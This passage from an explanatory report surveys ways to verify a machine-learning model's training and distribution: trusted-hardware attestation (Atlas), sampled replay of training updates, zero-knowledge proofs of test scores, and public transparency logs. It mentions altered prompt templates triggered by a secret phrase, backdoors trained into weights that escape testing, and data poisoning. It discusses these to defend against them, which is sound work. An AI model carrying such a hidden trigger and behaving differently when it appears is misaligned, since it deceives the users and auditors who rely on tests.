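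*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that collects this evidence automatically while the work is under way. The system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. Each step, such as cleaning the data or training the model, goes roughly as follows.

1. Atlas hashes everything that goes into the step and checks it against earlier records.
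2. The step runs inside the protected area, and the processor produces a signed statement of which software it loaded.
3. Atlas hashes the results and signs a record of the inputs, results and software, using a key created inside the protected area.
4. It includes the hashes of the records for the step's inputs, so that a verifier can trace the model back to its data.
5. It sends the record to an extended version of Rekor, which checks the signatures before adding the record to the log.

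If the oceanographers rented computers for training, they could use Atlas to check whether the rental company had skipped a step or replaced the dataset. Spoczynski and colleagues reported that Atlas added less than 8% to training time in tests they describe as preliminary. They adapted two existing models, one for language and one for ranking search results, and did not train a large model from scratch.

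Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the log's operator and the verifiers are honest, so its evidence is only as reliable as they are. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as timing. Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for this kind of evidence is still limited on GPUs, where most large-model training takes place.

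A statement about which software a processor loaded also doesn't show what happened next. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) says that existing systems of this kind record only the starting configuration. The paper's system adds proof that the requested operation ran and that nothing else affected its result. Its average overhead per request ranged from 1.07× for decision trees to 2.13× for simple neural networks, both of which are far smaller than modern language models.

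### Replaying parts of the training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid special hardware by checking a random sample of the training work. Training is a series of small updates to the model's weights, each made after processing a batch of data. For every update, their software records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. Each record depends on the previous one, so the trainer can't remove an update from the middle without detection.

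The software then repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that it gets the same result. If it picks each update independently, its chance of catching a trainer who falsified n of them is:

```
1 − 0.99^n

n = 10     10%
n = 100    63%
n = 500    99%
```

A trainer who falsifies only a few updates will probably go undetected. Liu and Sharma argue that this matters little in practice, because their tests almost always detected false data in the amounts that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model. For a model with two billion parameters, recording and checking added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Because the record covers every batch, trainers can also use it to show which data they left out of training.

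However, the trainer controls the computer that runs these checks. To keep the system fast, Liu and Sharma put the part that signs the records in a deliberately scrambled program and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, one of the intended uses, but a company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat might well manage to alter or imitate the program.

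A mathematical proof of the whole training process would remove the need to trust the program or the hardware, but producing one would take far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a fairly small image model.

### Testing the finished model

Liang and colleagues prove only the model's score on a test. The trainer publishes a commitment to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the questions. The trainer can't then adjust the model to suit the questions, because the proof works only for the committed weights. The auditor learns the score without seeing the weights or the training data.

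Proving a result took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main calculations on a single text of 512 tokens (short pieces of words), so a thorough audit would take much longer.

The harbour doesn't need such a proof for the oceanographers' model, because it has the weights and can run any test itself. It should test the compressed copy with the template and wrapper it plans to use, since each of these can change the answers. But the altered templates in the experiment by Fogel and colleagues would have passed any test that didn't include the secret phrase, and a backdoor trained into the weights would escape detection in the same way.

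### What a public log could add

A log can preserve claims about a model and show when somebody made them, but its operator cannot tell whether they are true. The table separates what a log could contribute from the work that would remain.

| Problem | What a public log could provide | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model while compressing it | Results from people who have tried to rebuild the copy | An exact rebuild from the signed original |
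| Someone alters a template or wrapper | The hash of the publisher's complete release | Software that checks every file before use |
| A trainer changes the list of training data afterwards | A commitment dated before training | Evidence that the trainer used that data |
| A trainer gives a false account of the training | A permanent copy of the account | Trusted hardware or replayed updates |
| The data is poisoned, or the trainer adds a backdoor | The name of whoever signed the model, and their claims about it | Inspection of the data and tests of the model's behaviour |

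A log seems most useful for compressed copies, because one person's rebuild can serve everyone who downloads the same file. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, where nobody could remove a report of a mismatch unnoticed. The harbour could then look up its copy in the log without compressing the model itself. It would have to decide which rebuilders to trust, since a dishonest one could report a false match. But one honest rebuilder with the right settings would be enough to expose an altered copy.

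The oceanographers could also watch such a log for compressed copies of their model if each entry included the original's hash. Rekor doesn't offer this today. The entry for a compressed copy would carry the volunteer's name and often only a hash of the signed statement, so the oceanographers' monitor would have nothing to match.
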